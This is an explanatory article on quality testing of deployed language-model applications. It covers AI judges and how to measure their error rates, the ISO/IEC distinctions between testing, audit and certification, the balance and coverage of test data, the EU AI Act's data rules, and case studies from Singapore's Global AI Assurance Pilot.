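# Measuring the quality of deployed AI products with AI judges, and what a certificate should rest on

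## What is tested, who grades it and what a certificate claims

Quality testing of AI products means checking whether an application that runs on a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) does its job well enough to go on sale or stay in service. Testers send the application a set of inputs, grade its outputs and compare the results with a standard. Increasingly, a second language model, called an AI judge, does the grading, a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Some testing bodies now issue certificates based on such results. How much a certificate means depends on what the testers tested, which inputs they chose and how often the judge was wrong.

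### One question, from input to grade

In an invented example, an online shop for kitchen goods runs a chat assistant, and a customer writes that she bought a kettle 40 days ago, has opened the box and wants to return it. A filter first screens her message for anything the assistant should not handle, such as a card number. A search component then retrieves the returns policy from the shop's documents. Under the policy, customers can return unopened goods within 60 days and opened goods within 30, and the shop repairs or replaces faulty goods for free for two years. The language model receives her question, the policy and a page of standing instructions from the shop, and produces a reply. A second filter screens the reply before she sees it. A good reply tells her that the 30 days have run out but that the shop will still repair or replace the kettle if it is faulty. A person or a program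 then grades the reply.

The product is this whole arrangement, and the underlying model is only the part that produces the text. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists much the same components: an input filter, standing instructions (the "system prompt"), outside documents, the model and an output filter.

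Suppose the search component retrieves last year's policy, which gave 60 days for everything. The model summarises it correctly, but the customer gets a wrong answer. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the fault, and a better model would not have fixed it. Conversely, IMDA warns that an application can give the right answer after retrieving irrelevant documents, so that a correct output hides a fault. Its guide therefore recommends testing the whole application as a user meets it, and then testing the components. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating an agent, a product that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, means evaluating the model and the surrounding software together.

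### The four parts of a test

IMDA compares a test of this kind to a school exam. The test set is the question paper, often with an answer key. The shop's test set might hold the kettle question and 999 others, each with notes on what a right answer must contain. The evaluator grades the replies, and the metric turns the grades into a number, here the pass rate, which is the share of replies that meet the criteria. The pass mark is the pass rate the product has to reach, and the shop should set it before anyone sees a result. IMDA does not set a single pass mark for all applications, because a medical diagnosis app needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry service.

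Metrics need more care than the exam comparison suggests, because a language model can answer the same question differently on each run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding three times out of three is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once in three is about 98%. A tester could report any of these figures for the same product. For a customer-service assistant, where people expect the same answer every time, Anthropic recommends measuring how often it succeeds on every attempt.

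The evaluator also needs written criteria, which together form a rubric. For the kettle question four lines might do:

1. The reply tells the customer that the 30-day limit for opened goods has passed.
2. It tells her that the shop will repair or replace a faulty kettle within two years.
3. It promises nothing that the current returns policy does not contain.
4. It is easy to follow.

A reply passes only if it meets all four criteria. The last one, "easy to follow", is weak because two people could easily disagree about whether a reply meets it. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a task, and it says vague rubrics produce inconsistent grades. "Names the next step the customer should take" would be a better criterion.

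### Fixed rules, people and AI judges

The cheapest evaluator is a fixed rule in code. A rule that searches the reply for "30 days" runs instantly and gives the same verdict every time. But it fails a good reply that gives the limit as "a month", and passes a bad one that tells the customer she has 30 days left. Rules work much better when the fact to check is in a database. They can then catch an agent that says it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. In a refund test that Anthropic sketches, code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within a limit of 100 and left the ticket resolved. An AI judge then grades what code cannot, namely whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up.

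People remain the reference for everything else, above all where a mistake has serious consequences or the criteria call for professional knowledge. But if a reviewer needs three minutes per reply, a thousand replies take 50 hours, and the shop has to pay for those hours again whenever it changes the instructions or the model.

AI judges came into use because of this bottleneck and because free text has many right answers. Before them, automatic grading of free text mostly meant counting the words an output shared with a reference answer. "You can return the kettle" and "you cannot return the kettle" get similar scores on such a count. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, describe the same problems in medicine, where expert grading is slow and expensive and word-overlap scores do not measure whether a clinical text is correct. They found 134 healthcare studies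 published between January 2023 and February 2026 that used AI judges. Where those studies checked the judge against people, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied considerably between tasks.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported an early and influential test of AI judges, called MT-Bench. OpenAI's model GPT-4 and 58 expert-level people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of chatbot answers to 80 two-part questions. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time; with ties included, the figures for the first part of each question were 66% and 63%. Judges and products have both changed since. IMDA's guide, from January 2026, gave GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as examples of off-the-shelf judges, and many products now issue refunds and edit records,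 while the chatbots of 2023 only produced text. The 85% figure is therefore no guide to how well a given judge grades a given product today. It also comes from choosing between two answers, which is a different task from deciding whether one answer is good enough.

IMDA recommends AI judges for open-ended grading at scale, as a supplement to expert reviewers. It warns that a judge may give different verdicts on different runs, favour longer outputs or share the weakness being tested. For example, a model that misses veiled insults will also miss them as a judge. Developers can train a judge for one quality, such as toxicity. IMDA considers such judges more consistent, but they cost more to build and may not work well outside their purpose.

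### How often the judge is wrong

To find a judge's error rates, testers need a validation sample, a batch of outputs that both qualified people and the judge have graded. The people's verdicts, or human labels, count as correct. Two rates then describe the judge:

- The **true-pass rate** is the share of good outputs that the judge passes.
- The **true-fail rate** is the share of bad outputs that the judge fails.

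Statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses them to correct a measured pass rate for the judge's mistakes.

Test reports often give a single number instead. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of all outputs on which judge and people reach the same verdict. It is an average of the two rates above, weighted by how many outputs are good and how many are bad:

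raw agreement = (share good × true-pass rate) + (share bad × true-fail rate)

When almost everything is good, the second term hardly counts.

Cohen's kappa is an attempt to repair this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) works through a teaching example in which two obstetricians each sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. One calls 6 abnormal (30%), the other 9 (45%), and they agree on 17 (85%). If each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of traces on average. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

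Now suppose the kitchen shop's assistant gives 1,000 replies, of which people rate 950 good and 50 bad, and the judge passes every one. It agrees with people on 950 replies, or 95%. Chance agreement is also 95%, because a judge that always passes matches people whenever they pass a reply. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95), which is zero. The true-pass rate is 100%, but the true-fail rate is 0% because the judge caught none of the 50 bad replies. Lee and colleagues use the same extreme case to show that the measured pass rate will also be 100% however bad the product is.

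A judge that catches some failures can score lower on raw agreement than one that catches none. If a second judge passes 912 of the 950 good replies and fails 30 of the 50 bad ones, it catches 60% of the failures, but its raw agreement is 94.2%, slightly below the 95% of the judge that passes everything. Kappa ranks the two correctly, at about 0.48 for the second judge and zero for the one that passes everything.

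However, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that kappa can fall towards zero when one kind of output is rare, even if the judge handles the rare kind well. A judge with a true-pass rate of 95% and a true-fail rate of 90% has a kappa of 0.85 when half the outputs are good. When 99% are good, the same judge's kappa drops to about 0.25 solely because the mix of outputs has changed.

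The choice of metric can decide which judge a company adopts. Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compare two real judges on 1,000 outputs, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable outputs. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B scores higher on raw agreement, by 90% to 85%, and on kappa, by about 0.42 to 0.38 on the same counts. Collot and colleagues prefer A because it has the higher balanced accuracy, the plain average of the true-pass and true-fail rates, at 0.81 to B's 0.75. Their argument concerns judges used to rank models against each other. The choice seems less clear-cut for a company screening its own product, since A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, and which judge is better depends on how much harm a violation does. Readers can weigh this trade-off only if the test report gives both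 the true-pass and true-fail rates.

All of this treats the human labels as the truth, but people disagree too. In the obstetricians' example, five doctors in all read the same 20 traces, and the number each marked abnormal ranged from 6 to 12. Lee and colleagues assume that the graders either agree or have settled their differences by a procedure fixed in advance. A tester who makes that assumption should be able to describe the procedure.

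### Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation

A company that advertises "certified AI" may be referring to quite different kinds of work. The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint document of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies.

In that vocabulary, testing is the "determination of one or more characteristics" of something by a set procedure. Sending the shop's assistant 1,000 questions and finding that 940 replies pass is a test. In an audit, auditors gather information and objectively evaluate how far something meets stated requirements. They can examine a product, but under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, they examine how an organisation runs its AI work. At the shop, they might ask who approves changes to the assistant and what happens to complaints.

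Certification is a statement that the requirements are met, made by a third party that is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. If the shop issues the statement about its own assistant, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial. The Singapore Accreditation Council opened an accreditation scheme for the management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in February 2025 (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). ISO/IEC (2025) has since published requirements for certifiers as ISO/IEC 42006.

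EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports the announcement, on 18 May 2026, of a programme to accredit companies that test AI products. Assessors look at a firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*. Accreditation gives a buyer some reason to trust the tester, but no evidence about products the firm has yet to test. Similarly, the shop could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a fully accredited certifier even if its assistant gave every kettle customer the wrong answer, because the certificate covers how the company manages AI, not the assistant's replies.

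A certificate on the product itself makes a narrower and more useful claim, that this version, in this use, met these requirements in these tests on this date. The four limits follow from ISO/IEC's definitions, though the wording is not ISO/IEC's. A statement of conformity has an object, which for an AI product includes the documents and instructions as well as the model, so a new returns policy makes a slightly different product. The statement also has a scope, so a pass on questions about returns does not cover questions about electrical safety. It covers only the requirements that someone specified and checked. Two certificates may be hard to compare on these requirements because a common method is still being developed. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking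 and adversarial testing of generative AI.

The date matters because products change after the test. If the shop tests in March and switches to another underlying model in June, the March results are for a product that customers can no longer use. ISO/IEC provides for this with surveillance, which means systematically repeating the assessment to keep the statement valid. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the statement if the product no longer meets the requirements.

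## Balance and coverage of test data: an electricity forecasting system graded under ISO/IEC 25059

A pass rate is an average over inputs that somebody chose. If those inputs differ from what users send, the average can mislead even when every grade is correct. The test set may contain the right kinds of input in the wrong proportions (a problem of balance) or leave some kinds out (a problem of coverage). A small Spanish case study is useful on both points because the testers could measure how much of the system their data had reached.

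In *Towards Quality Assessment of AI Systems* (2025), Oviedo Lama, Guerrero Sosa and colleagues graded a system that forecasts electricity consumption for the customers of one substation. For a given day and type of customer, it predicts how strongly the day's conditions will affect consumption, and in which direction. The seven customer types are street lighting, family houses, garages, businesses, churches, industrial buildings and "sporadic" users. The system uses 14 variables, including season, temperature, rain, hours of sunshine and whether the day is a holiday, and it contains 266 fuzzy rules. A fuzzy rule is an if-then statement whose conditions can be partly true. An example might be "if it is winter, the day is cold and the customer is a family house, consumption rises sharply", where a day at 12 degrees could count as partly cold and partly mild. The specification required an accuracy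 above 60%.

The forecasting system always produces the same forecast from the same input, and testers can check its forecasts against what customers actually consumed. It is not a language model, and no AI judge graded it. The problem with the test data also applies to chat assistants, because an average depends on the test inputs whatever system produces the outputs, even if a perfect judge grades them.

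### A quality model without numbers

ISO/IEC 25059, first published in June 2023, adapts an older software quality model, ISO/IEC 25010, to AI. Testers can usually expect a function in conventional software to give the right result every time. AI systems often fail to do this, so ISO (2022), in a draft circulated before publication, tells testers to measure both correct and incorrect results carefully. The standard also adds qualities that matter more for AI, such as robustness (maintaining performance under any circumstances) and an operator's ability to step in before harm occurs.

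Oviedo Lama and colleagues graded one branch of the model, "functional suitability", which has four parts:

- **Completeness:** the functions cover the users' requirements.
- **Correctness:** the results are right, to the precision needed.
- **Appropriateness:** the functions help users do their tasks.
- **Adaptability:** the system can use new data, or the results of earlier actions, in later predictions.

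The standard defines these qualities but does not set a minimum acceptable score. Its companion guide, ISO/IEC TS 25058 (ISO, 2024), gives no exact measurements or thresholds either, because they vary with the system. ISO is now preparing a second edition of the guide that will contain quality measures.

The Spanish group therefore had to supply the numbers itself. In *Entorno para la Evaluación de la Adecuación Funcional en Sistemas IA* (2024), Oviedo Lama, Rodríguez Monje and Piattini Velthuis describe a hierarchy that starts from simple counts, such as how many requirements the developers have implemented and tested. They use the counts to score a handful of properties from 0 to 100, the property scores to score the four parts on the same scale, and the part scores to give a grade from 1 to 5. The group also adapted an evaluation process from another standard, ISO/IEC 25040, and wrote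 software to do the calculations.

The rule for correctness has a large effect on the grade. Testers run each test case many times with different data. If the share of correct results reaches the rate in the specification, the requirement counts as "exact". The score depends on how many of the implemented requirements are exact. If the specification requires 60%, a system that achieves 61% gets 100 points, the same as one that achieves 99%.

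The rule for adaptability is odder, because the group defines adaptability as the ability to improve with experience but gives credit for it whenever accuracy exceeds the required rate. The forecasting system's results stay the same until someone changes its rules, yet it scored 100 points for adaptability, in effect getting full marks twice for one accuracy result.

### How the system got 3 out of 5

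The system had to predict the level of the effect and its direction, and each requirement had one test case. To build the test data, the evaluators and developers picked four random dates in every month for each of the seven customer types, with at least one on a weekend. They regarded the result as representative. It does spread the tests evenly over the year and give weekends roughly their natural share.

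Then they counted the rules that the tests had exercised. The first measurement gave 34.61%, or about 92 of the 266. The developers added data for rules the tests had missed, and the second measurement gave 41.35%, or 110 rules, which left 156 untested. With the deadline approaching, the evaluators graded the system on the second measurement.

The number of runs is unclear. Seven customer types, four dates and twelve months make 336 runs per test case, but the paper gives 338. Its text gives that figure before the first measurement and again for the second, although the developers had added data in between to allow more runs. One table lists 338 runs as a characteristic of the system, and another gives coverage for both measurements without run counts. Readers therefore cannot tell how many extra runs it took to reach the 18 additional rules.

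The gap arose because the people who chose the data had assumed that spring and autumn days are mild, but the system also had rules for hot and cold days in those seasons. Random dates seldom land on such days, so adding more dates at random is a slow way to find the missing cases.

The scores came out as follows:

| Part of functional suitability | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 50 | 100 for implementing both requirements, 0 for completeness of the tests |
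| Correctness | 100 | accuracy slightly above 60% on both requirements |
| Appropriateness | 100 | the one specified usage goal met |
| Adaptability | 100 | both requirements counted as improved |
| Overall grade | 3 out of 5 | |

The 100 for correctness is less secure than it looks. Oviedo Lama and colleagues report the accuracy only as slightly higher than the required 60%. The group's own method uses a standard formula to set the number of runs:

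n = Z² × p × q / e²

Here n is the number of runs, e is the error the tester will accept, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The chances of a correct and an incorrect result, p and q, are both set at 0.5 because nobody knows them in advance. With 338 runs, e is about 5.3 percentage points. A measured accuracy of 62% could easily come from a system whose true accuracy is 58%, which would score 0 on this scale instead of 100.

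The overall grade also hides the zero. Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, describes a weighted sum as a common way to combine scores. With equal weights, the four parts here would average 87.5 out of 100. The Spanish group's method is stricter, yet it still gave a middling grade to a system whose tests had missed most of its rules. Oviedo Lama and colleagues want tighter thresholds, so that a system with a zero for one property cannot reach 3. Trenta notes that ISO/IEC 25040 allows either a score or a pass or fail result, and considers pass or fail sufficient for certification.

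 A certifier using pass or fail could set a minimum for each part, which this system would have missed on test completeness.

The company that owns the system promised to study its rules and improve its testing in future projects. But it decided not to extend the test data for this one in the short term, because it lacked the staff and time and its users were satisfied. That may have been sensible, though user satisfaction is mainly evidence of how the system performs on ordinary days, which the tests had already covered better than unusual ones.

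### When the test mix differs from the customers

The sampling plan gave churches as many test runs as family houses. Whether that is a fault depends on what the accuracy figure is for. If the system makes one forecast a day for each customer type, equal numbers of runs give the average accuracy per forecast. Finding the accuracy that a typical customer experiences would require weighting each type by its number of customers, since a substation may serve hundreds of houses and one church. The paper reports neither the accuracy for each type nor the real mix of customers, so readers cannot calculate this weighted figure.

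A tester who has both can correct the average:

expected pass rate in use = sum over groups of (share in real use × pass rate in the group)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seven customer types have equal shares of the test. Six of them reach 75% and family houses reach only 40%. The plain average is 70%, comfortably above the required 60%. But if family houses make up 70% of customers, the sum looks like this:

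| Group | Share of test | Share in use | Pass rate | Contribution in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family houses | 14.3% | 70% | 40% | 28.0 points |
| Other six types | 85.7% | 30% | 75% | 22.5 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 70% in the test | 50.5% in use |

The same forecasts that passed the test now fall well short. At these pass rates, the system drops below 60% when family houses make up more than about 43% of customers.

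Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, however. If each type had 48 runs, as in the sampling plan, the 48 runs for family houses would carry 70% of the weight. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance in sampling could have moved the estimate, would widen from about 5 points either side to about 10, running from roughly 41% to 60%. A careful tester would want more runs on family houses before rejecting the system.

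The tester could have avoided reweighting by building a test set that matches real traffic. Of 336 runs, 235 would then be on family houses, and the plain average would estimate the pass rate in use. But if churches were 1% of customers, they would get three runs, far too few to tell whether the system works for them. Oversampling rare groups gives them enough runs, but the results must then be reweighted to estimate the overall pass rate in use. Under ISO's guide, test data should represent actual operating conditions, and testers should also test known groups to detect bias. Oversampling with reweighting can serve both purposes, provided the tester records each input's group and knows each group's share of real traffic.

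Those shares are often uncertain, especially before launch, and they differ between buyers. A test report that gives the pass rate for each group lets buyers apply their own shares, which a single average does not. The groups also need to be based on whatever affects quality, which for a chat assistant might be the topic, the user's language or the length of the input. Testers can correct poor balance after the test by reweighting the results, but they need to run more tests to fix poor coverage. Reweighting by customer type would not have repaired the Spanish test's gap in spring and autumn weather, because the formula needs a pass rate for every group and untested groups have no pass rate.

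### Coverage without a list of rules

The Spanish testers had 266 rules to count. A language model has no such list, so testers have to draw one up from the product's job: its documents, tools, users and possible harms.

Testers of the kitchen shop's assistant can begin by listing the situations that matter under its returns policy. Goods are opened or unopened, faulty or not, and the customer bought them up to 30 days ago, 31 to 60 days ago or earlier. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 situations, and the kettle question belongs to one of them. A test set that reaches nine of the twelve has 75% coverage, even if it contains 1,000 questions. Allowing for three languages and two lengths of conversation turns the 12 situations into 72, and that still leaves out customers who misremember the purchase date or ask about two orders at once. Testers cannot cover every combination equally, so it makes sense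 to start with those where a wrong answer would do most harm.

Coverage of this kind is weaker evidence than coverage of rules. The testers wrote the list, and a short list is easy to cover completely, so a coverage figure means little unless the report includes the list. One question per situation is also not enough, because an assistant may handle "I opened the box" correctly but fail on "it's been on my worktop since Tuesday", although the same part of the policy applies to both. Oviedo Lama and colleagues likewise expect that AI systems without rules will need more test runs than their system did. In either kind of system, a test that reaches a situation can reveal a failure only if somebody checks the answer.

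The best way to check whether the list is complete is to compare it with real conversations. If the shop tries to sort a month of customers' questions into its 12 situations and a tenth fit none of them, the list is incomplete. ISO's guide recommends continuing to evaluate correctness on data from live operation, which would reveal such questions.

### Synthetic test data

Real inputs for rare situations can be hard to find, and a new product has no past users to supply them. Testers can then use a program or a language model to generate synthetic data. ISO's guide suggests using simulation to cover the full range of operation, and testing rare and abnormal events separately.

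For the forecasting system, a tester could invent an April day at 33 degrees to trigger one of the rules that random dates had missed. This would increase coverage but add nothing to the accuracy measurement, because no meter recorded consumption on that day to compare with the forecast. The tester can still check how forecasts relate to each other, a technique that ISO's guide lists as metamorphic testing. If engineers know that business customers use more cooling as a hot day gets hotter, a forecast that falls as the temperature rises suggests a faulty rule.

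Synthetic data work better for the shop, because the returns policy determines the right answer even for a customer who does not exist. A language model could write 50 versions of the kettle question in a few seconds, but they may resemble each other more than they resemble customers' messages. Generated questions are likely to be complete, polite and clear about the date of purchase, whereas a real customer might write "kettle dead, what now". A model that works from the policy will also tend to write questions the policy answers and miss those it doesn't. If the same underlying model writes the questions, answers them and grades the answers, a misunderstanding could go unnoticed at all three stages.

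Synthetic data also can't show the real mix of inputs, because the tester chooses the proportions. The shares in the reweighting formula therefore have to come from actual use. Reporting pass rates separately for real and synthetic inputs also helps. If the assistant passes 95% of synthetic questions about opened goods and 80% of real ones, the synthetic questions are probably too easy.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

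European law will require some of this of "high-risk" AI systems, which include tools for screening job applicants but would not normally include a shop's returns assistant. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the current text of that article of the AI Act, requires test data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, with as few errors and omissions as possible. The data must have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. They must also reflect the place and setting of use, as far as the system's purpose requires. Providers must identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them. For systems built without training a model, such as a set of hand-written rules, these requirements apply only to the test data.

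None of this is binding yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU product-safety law. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

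The amendment left the requirements for test data unchanged but moved the rules on sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, into a new Article 4a. Providers may use such data to detect and correct bias only if they cannot do so effectively with other data, including synthetic data. So a provider may have to try synthetic data first and record why they were not good enough.

Article 10 gives no figure for "sufficiently representative". Technical standards could make the phrase more concrete, and a provider that follows the officially recognised ones will be presumed to comply with the matching requirements. But according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and the others were still in development. The published standard covers quality management in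 organisations that provide AI systems.

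## Seventeen applications in Singapore's assurance pilot

Because there are few official standards, testers mostly have to decide for each product what counts as suitable data and a good answer. In early 2025, testers did this for 17 products in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed an AI application with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, a bank's email writer, an airport chatbot and an assistant for programmers.

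The AI Verify Foundation admitted only products that contained a language model, or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and that were already in service or intended to be. A firm other than the one that had built or deployed the product had to run technical tests on the whole application. A review of the company's procedures did not qualify. Nine of the products were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and five served the public.

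### What the testers measured, and how

Most pairs tested several risks and combined several methods, so the counts below overlap.

| Choice | Number of the 17 products |
|---|---|
| **Risk tested** | |
| Inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers | 15 |
| Breach of rules specific to the use | 9 |
| Harmful or offensive content | 9 |
| **Source of test inputs** | |
| Simulated unusual cases | 10 |
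| Data collected or written for the product | 9 |
| Adversarial testing | 7 |
| Standard benchmarks | 5 |
| **Evaluator** | |
| AI judge | 13 or 14 |
| People | 13 or 14 |
| Fixed rules | 9 or 10 |
| Similarity scores | 5 |
| Smaller models | 4 |

The counts are ranges because the table and text of the foundation's report don't match. The table lists 13 products with AI judges and 14 with human reviewers, while the text reverses those numbers. The counts for fixed rules also differ by one. Either way, AI judges and human reviewers were about equally common, and many testers used people to check the AI judges.

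Standard benchmarks were the least common source of inputs because they contain nothing about a company's own documents. Testers used them for general risks such as toxic language. For everything else they needed data that fitted the product. Finding or generating such data was a challenge for 13 of the 17 pairs, while no other difficulty affected more than five pairs.

UOB, a Singapore bank, has a chatbot that answers staff questions about companies from their public reports. The AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) explains that confidentiality prevented the bank from giving its tester, the consultancy PwC, the real prompts or the answers that its experts had checked. PwC wrote substitute prompts and answers based on public documents from ten arbitrarily chosen companies, and the bank reviewed the answers. Staff then had to copy each prompt by hand into a separate test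 version of the chatbot. The two firms spent about 600 hours on the project. They accepted that the results were only a proxy for the deployed tool's performance, and nobody outside the bank can tell how good a proxy they were.

Most testers used a few hundred test cases, partly because deciding what to test took much of the time. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds. A few hundred cases can give a rough pass rate but will usually miss rare failures.

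People can easily underestimate how many tests they need to catch a rare failure. If one reply in 10,000 fails, a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 92,000 independent tests. In a guest article in the foundation's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts would achieve this, but the chance with 10,000 tests is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. With 300 tests, it is 3%.

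### The hospital summariser and the missing polyp

Changi General Hospital uses a version of Anthropic's language model, Claude, to summarise reports on colonoscopies and on the tissue that doctors remove during them. Colonoscopies are bowel examinations in which doctors look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. The application extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and recommends follow-up under a US medical guideline.

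The hospital wanted to eventually use the summaries without someone checking each one, so it needed an automatic grade it could trust. It already had a score from a popular open-source tool for measuring summary quality, but doubted that the score matched expert judgement. One reason for such doubts, according to the AI Verify Foundation, is that such a score may weight every key claim equally, even though a wrong polyp count could make the whole summary unusable.

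Suppose a much simpler version of the real guideline, in which patients with one or two small polyps return in seven years, and patients with three or more, or with any polyp of at least 10 mm, return in three. A report describes three small polyps. One summary lists two but gets the other seven facts right, so it scores 7/8, or 87.5%. Another summary's only error is giving the size of the largest polyp as 6 mm instead of 5 mm, so it also scores 87.5%. The first error could delay the patient's next examination by four years, while the second would not affect its timing.

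Averaging over many reports hides the problem further. If the application miscounts polyps in 10 reports out of 100 and makes no other mistakes, it gets 790 of 800 facts right, or 98.75%. Giving the polyp count half of the total weight would lower the average only to 95%. A stricter rule would fail any summary with a wrong count, giving a pass rate of 90%. The hospital could also fail the whole product for a single miscount. Doctors should decide which rule is right, because the choice depends on what a miscount can do to a patient.

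In the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital and its tester, SoftServe, describe how they looked inside the application. The hospital changed its instructions so that the model returned the eight facts as labelled fields as well as making a recommendation. SoftServe then wrote scripts for two main checks inside the pipeline:

1. **Facts.** The script compares each extracted fact with the value that the hospital's experts had recorded.
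2. **Guideline.** The script contains the guideline as a series of if-then rules. It applies them to the extracted facts and compares the result with the application's recommendation.

Neither check needs an AI judge, because a script can compare "2" with "3" or "seven years" with "three years" without interpreting any prose. SoftServe also compared the final recommendation with the experts' own. Together the comparisons help to locate a fault:

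| Facts match the experts' | Recommendation follows from the extracted facts | Recommendation matches the experts' | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No fault found |
| No | Yes | No | The model misread the report |
| Yes | No | No | The model misapplied the guideline |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model misread the report, but another finding led to the same advice |

SoftServe found cases where the application got facts wrong but still gave the correct recommendation. Under the simplified rules, a patient with three polyps, one of them 12 mm across, should return in three years. If the application counts only two polyps, it still gives the right advice because of the large one. A test of the final recommendation alone would pass this case, but the same miscount could harm a patient whose polyps are all small.

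A mismatch could mean that the script was wrong, because SoftServe had left some unusual cases out of the guideline rules. The testers had planned to check the experts' reference answers for internal contradictions but did not do so during the pilot. The checks cover only the labelled fields and the recommendation, so they would miss an extra sentence of unsupported medical advice in the written summary, which was one of the risks the hospital had listed.

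The test used about 100 anonymised reports and took around 30 hours. The results are confidential, but with so few reports, even a high score would have been an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If 95 of 100 recommendations were correct, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 89% to 98%, compared with about 93% to 96% for 950 correct out of 1,000. SoftServe and the hospital concluded that 100 documents could not capture the variety of real reports, and they mention 1,000 as a sample size for predicting accuracy in use.

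They also suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and having the model quote the passage behind each fact so that a reviewer can check it quickly. Using the checks day to day would be harder, because the hospital's platform could not run the scripts without significant extra work.

Free text has no labelled fields to compare. Tookitaki's FinMate, which helps investigators examine alerts about possible money laundering, writes a narrative of each case. The AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes how the testing firm Resaro used a language model to extract names, dates and amounts from these narratives, but not to decide whether the narratives were good. Resaro then used rules to compare the extracted details with the known facts.

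Resaro measured precision, the share of stated facts that are correct, and recall, the share of required facts that appear correctly. If a case has ten required facts and the narrative states eight, seven of them correctly, precision is 87.5% and recall is 70%. An investigator needs both figures because a very short narrative can be precise but leave out most of the case. Both figures depend on the model that extracts facts from the narrative. If it misses a date that is there, FinMate's score falls because of the tester's mistake. Resaro also had to write its own scripts to handle inconsistent layouts.

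Resaro tested 400 narratives and asked FinMate's chatbot 300 questions. Resaro had no real client data, so it built artificial alerts whose facts it knew. A hundred of the narratives came from data with deliberate errors, such as negative ages.

### Two ways of checking a judge against people

The testers used AI judges for qualities that fixed rules measure poorly, such as whether an email is engaging. Two of the case studies give some detail on how people checked the judges.

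Standard Chartered has a tool that drafts emails for the staff who look after its wealthy clients. PwC, which tested this product too, turned the requirements in the tool's standing instructions into a checklist. An AI judge decided whether each draft met each requirement, such as avoiding promises about returns. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025), human experts then scored a subset of drafts by the same measures, and PwC compared their verdicts with the AI judge's as a "sanity check".

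Using the same criteria for both makes the comparison fair, but if the standing instructions leave out one of the bank's compliance rules, the tool will not follow it and the judge will not check for it. A checklist drawn from the bank's policies instead would be safer. The reported percentage of requirements met also has the polyp problem, because a draft that promises a client 8% a year but meets nine other requirements scores 90%.

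The published account doesn't state how many drafts the experts scored or how often they agreed with the judge. The bank initially supplied 20 invented customer profiles with two drafts each, and the firms later added more. Suppose the experts scored those 40 drafts and found four that broke a rule, and the judge caught all four. Its measured true-fail rate would be 100%, but the 95% confidence interval would extend down to about 40%. Checking a judge properly requires many bad outputs, and a decent product produces few. Testers can write flawed drafts on purpose, though these may be easier for the judge to detect than real mistakes.

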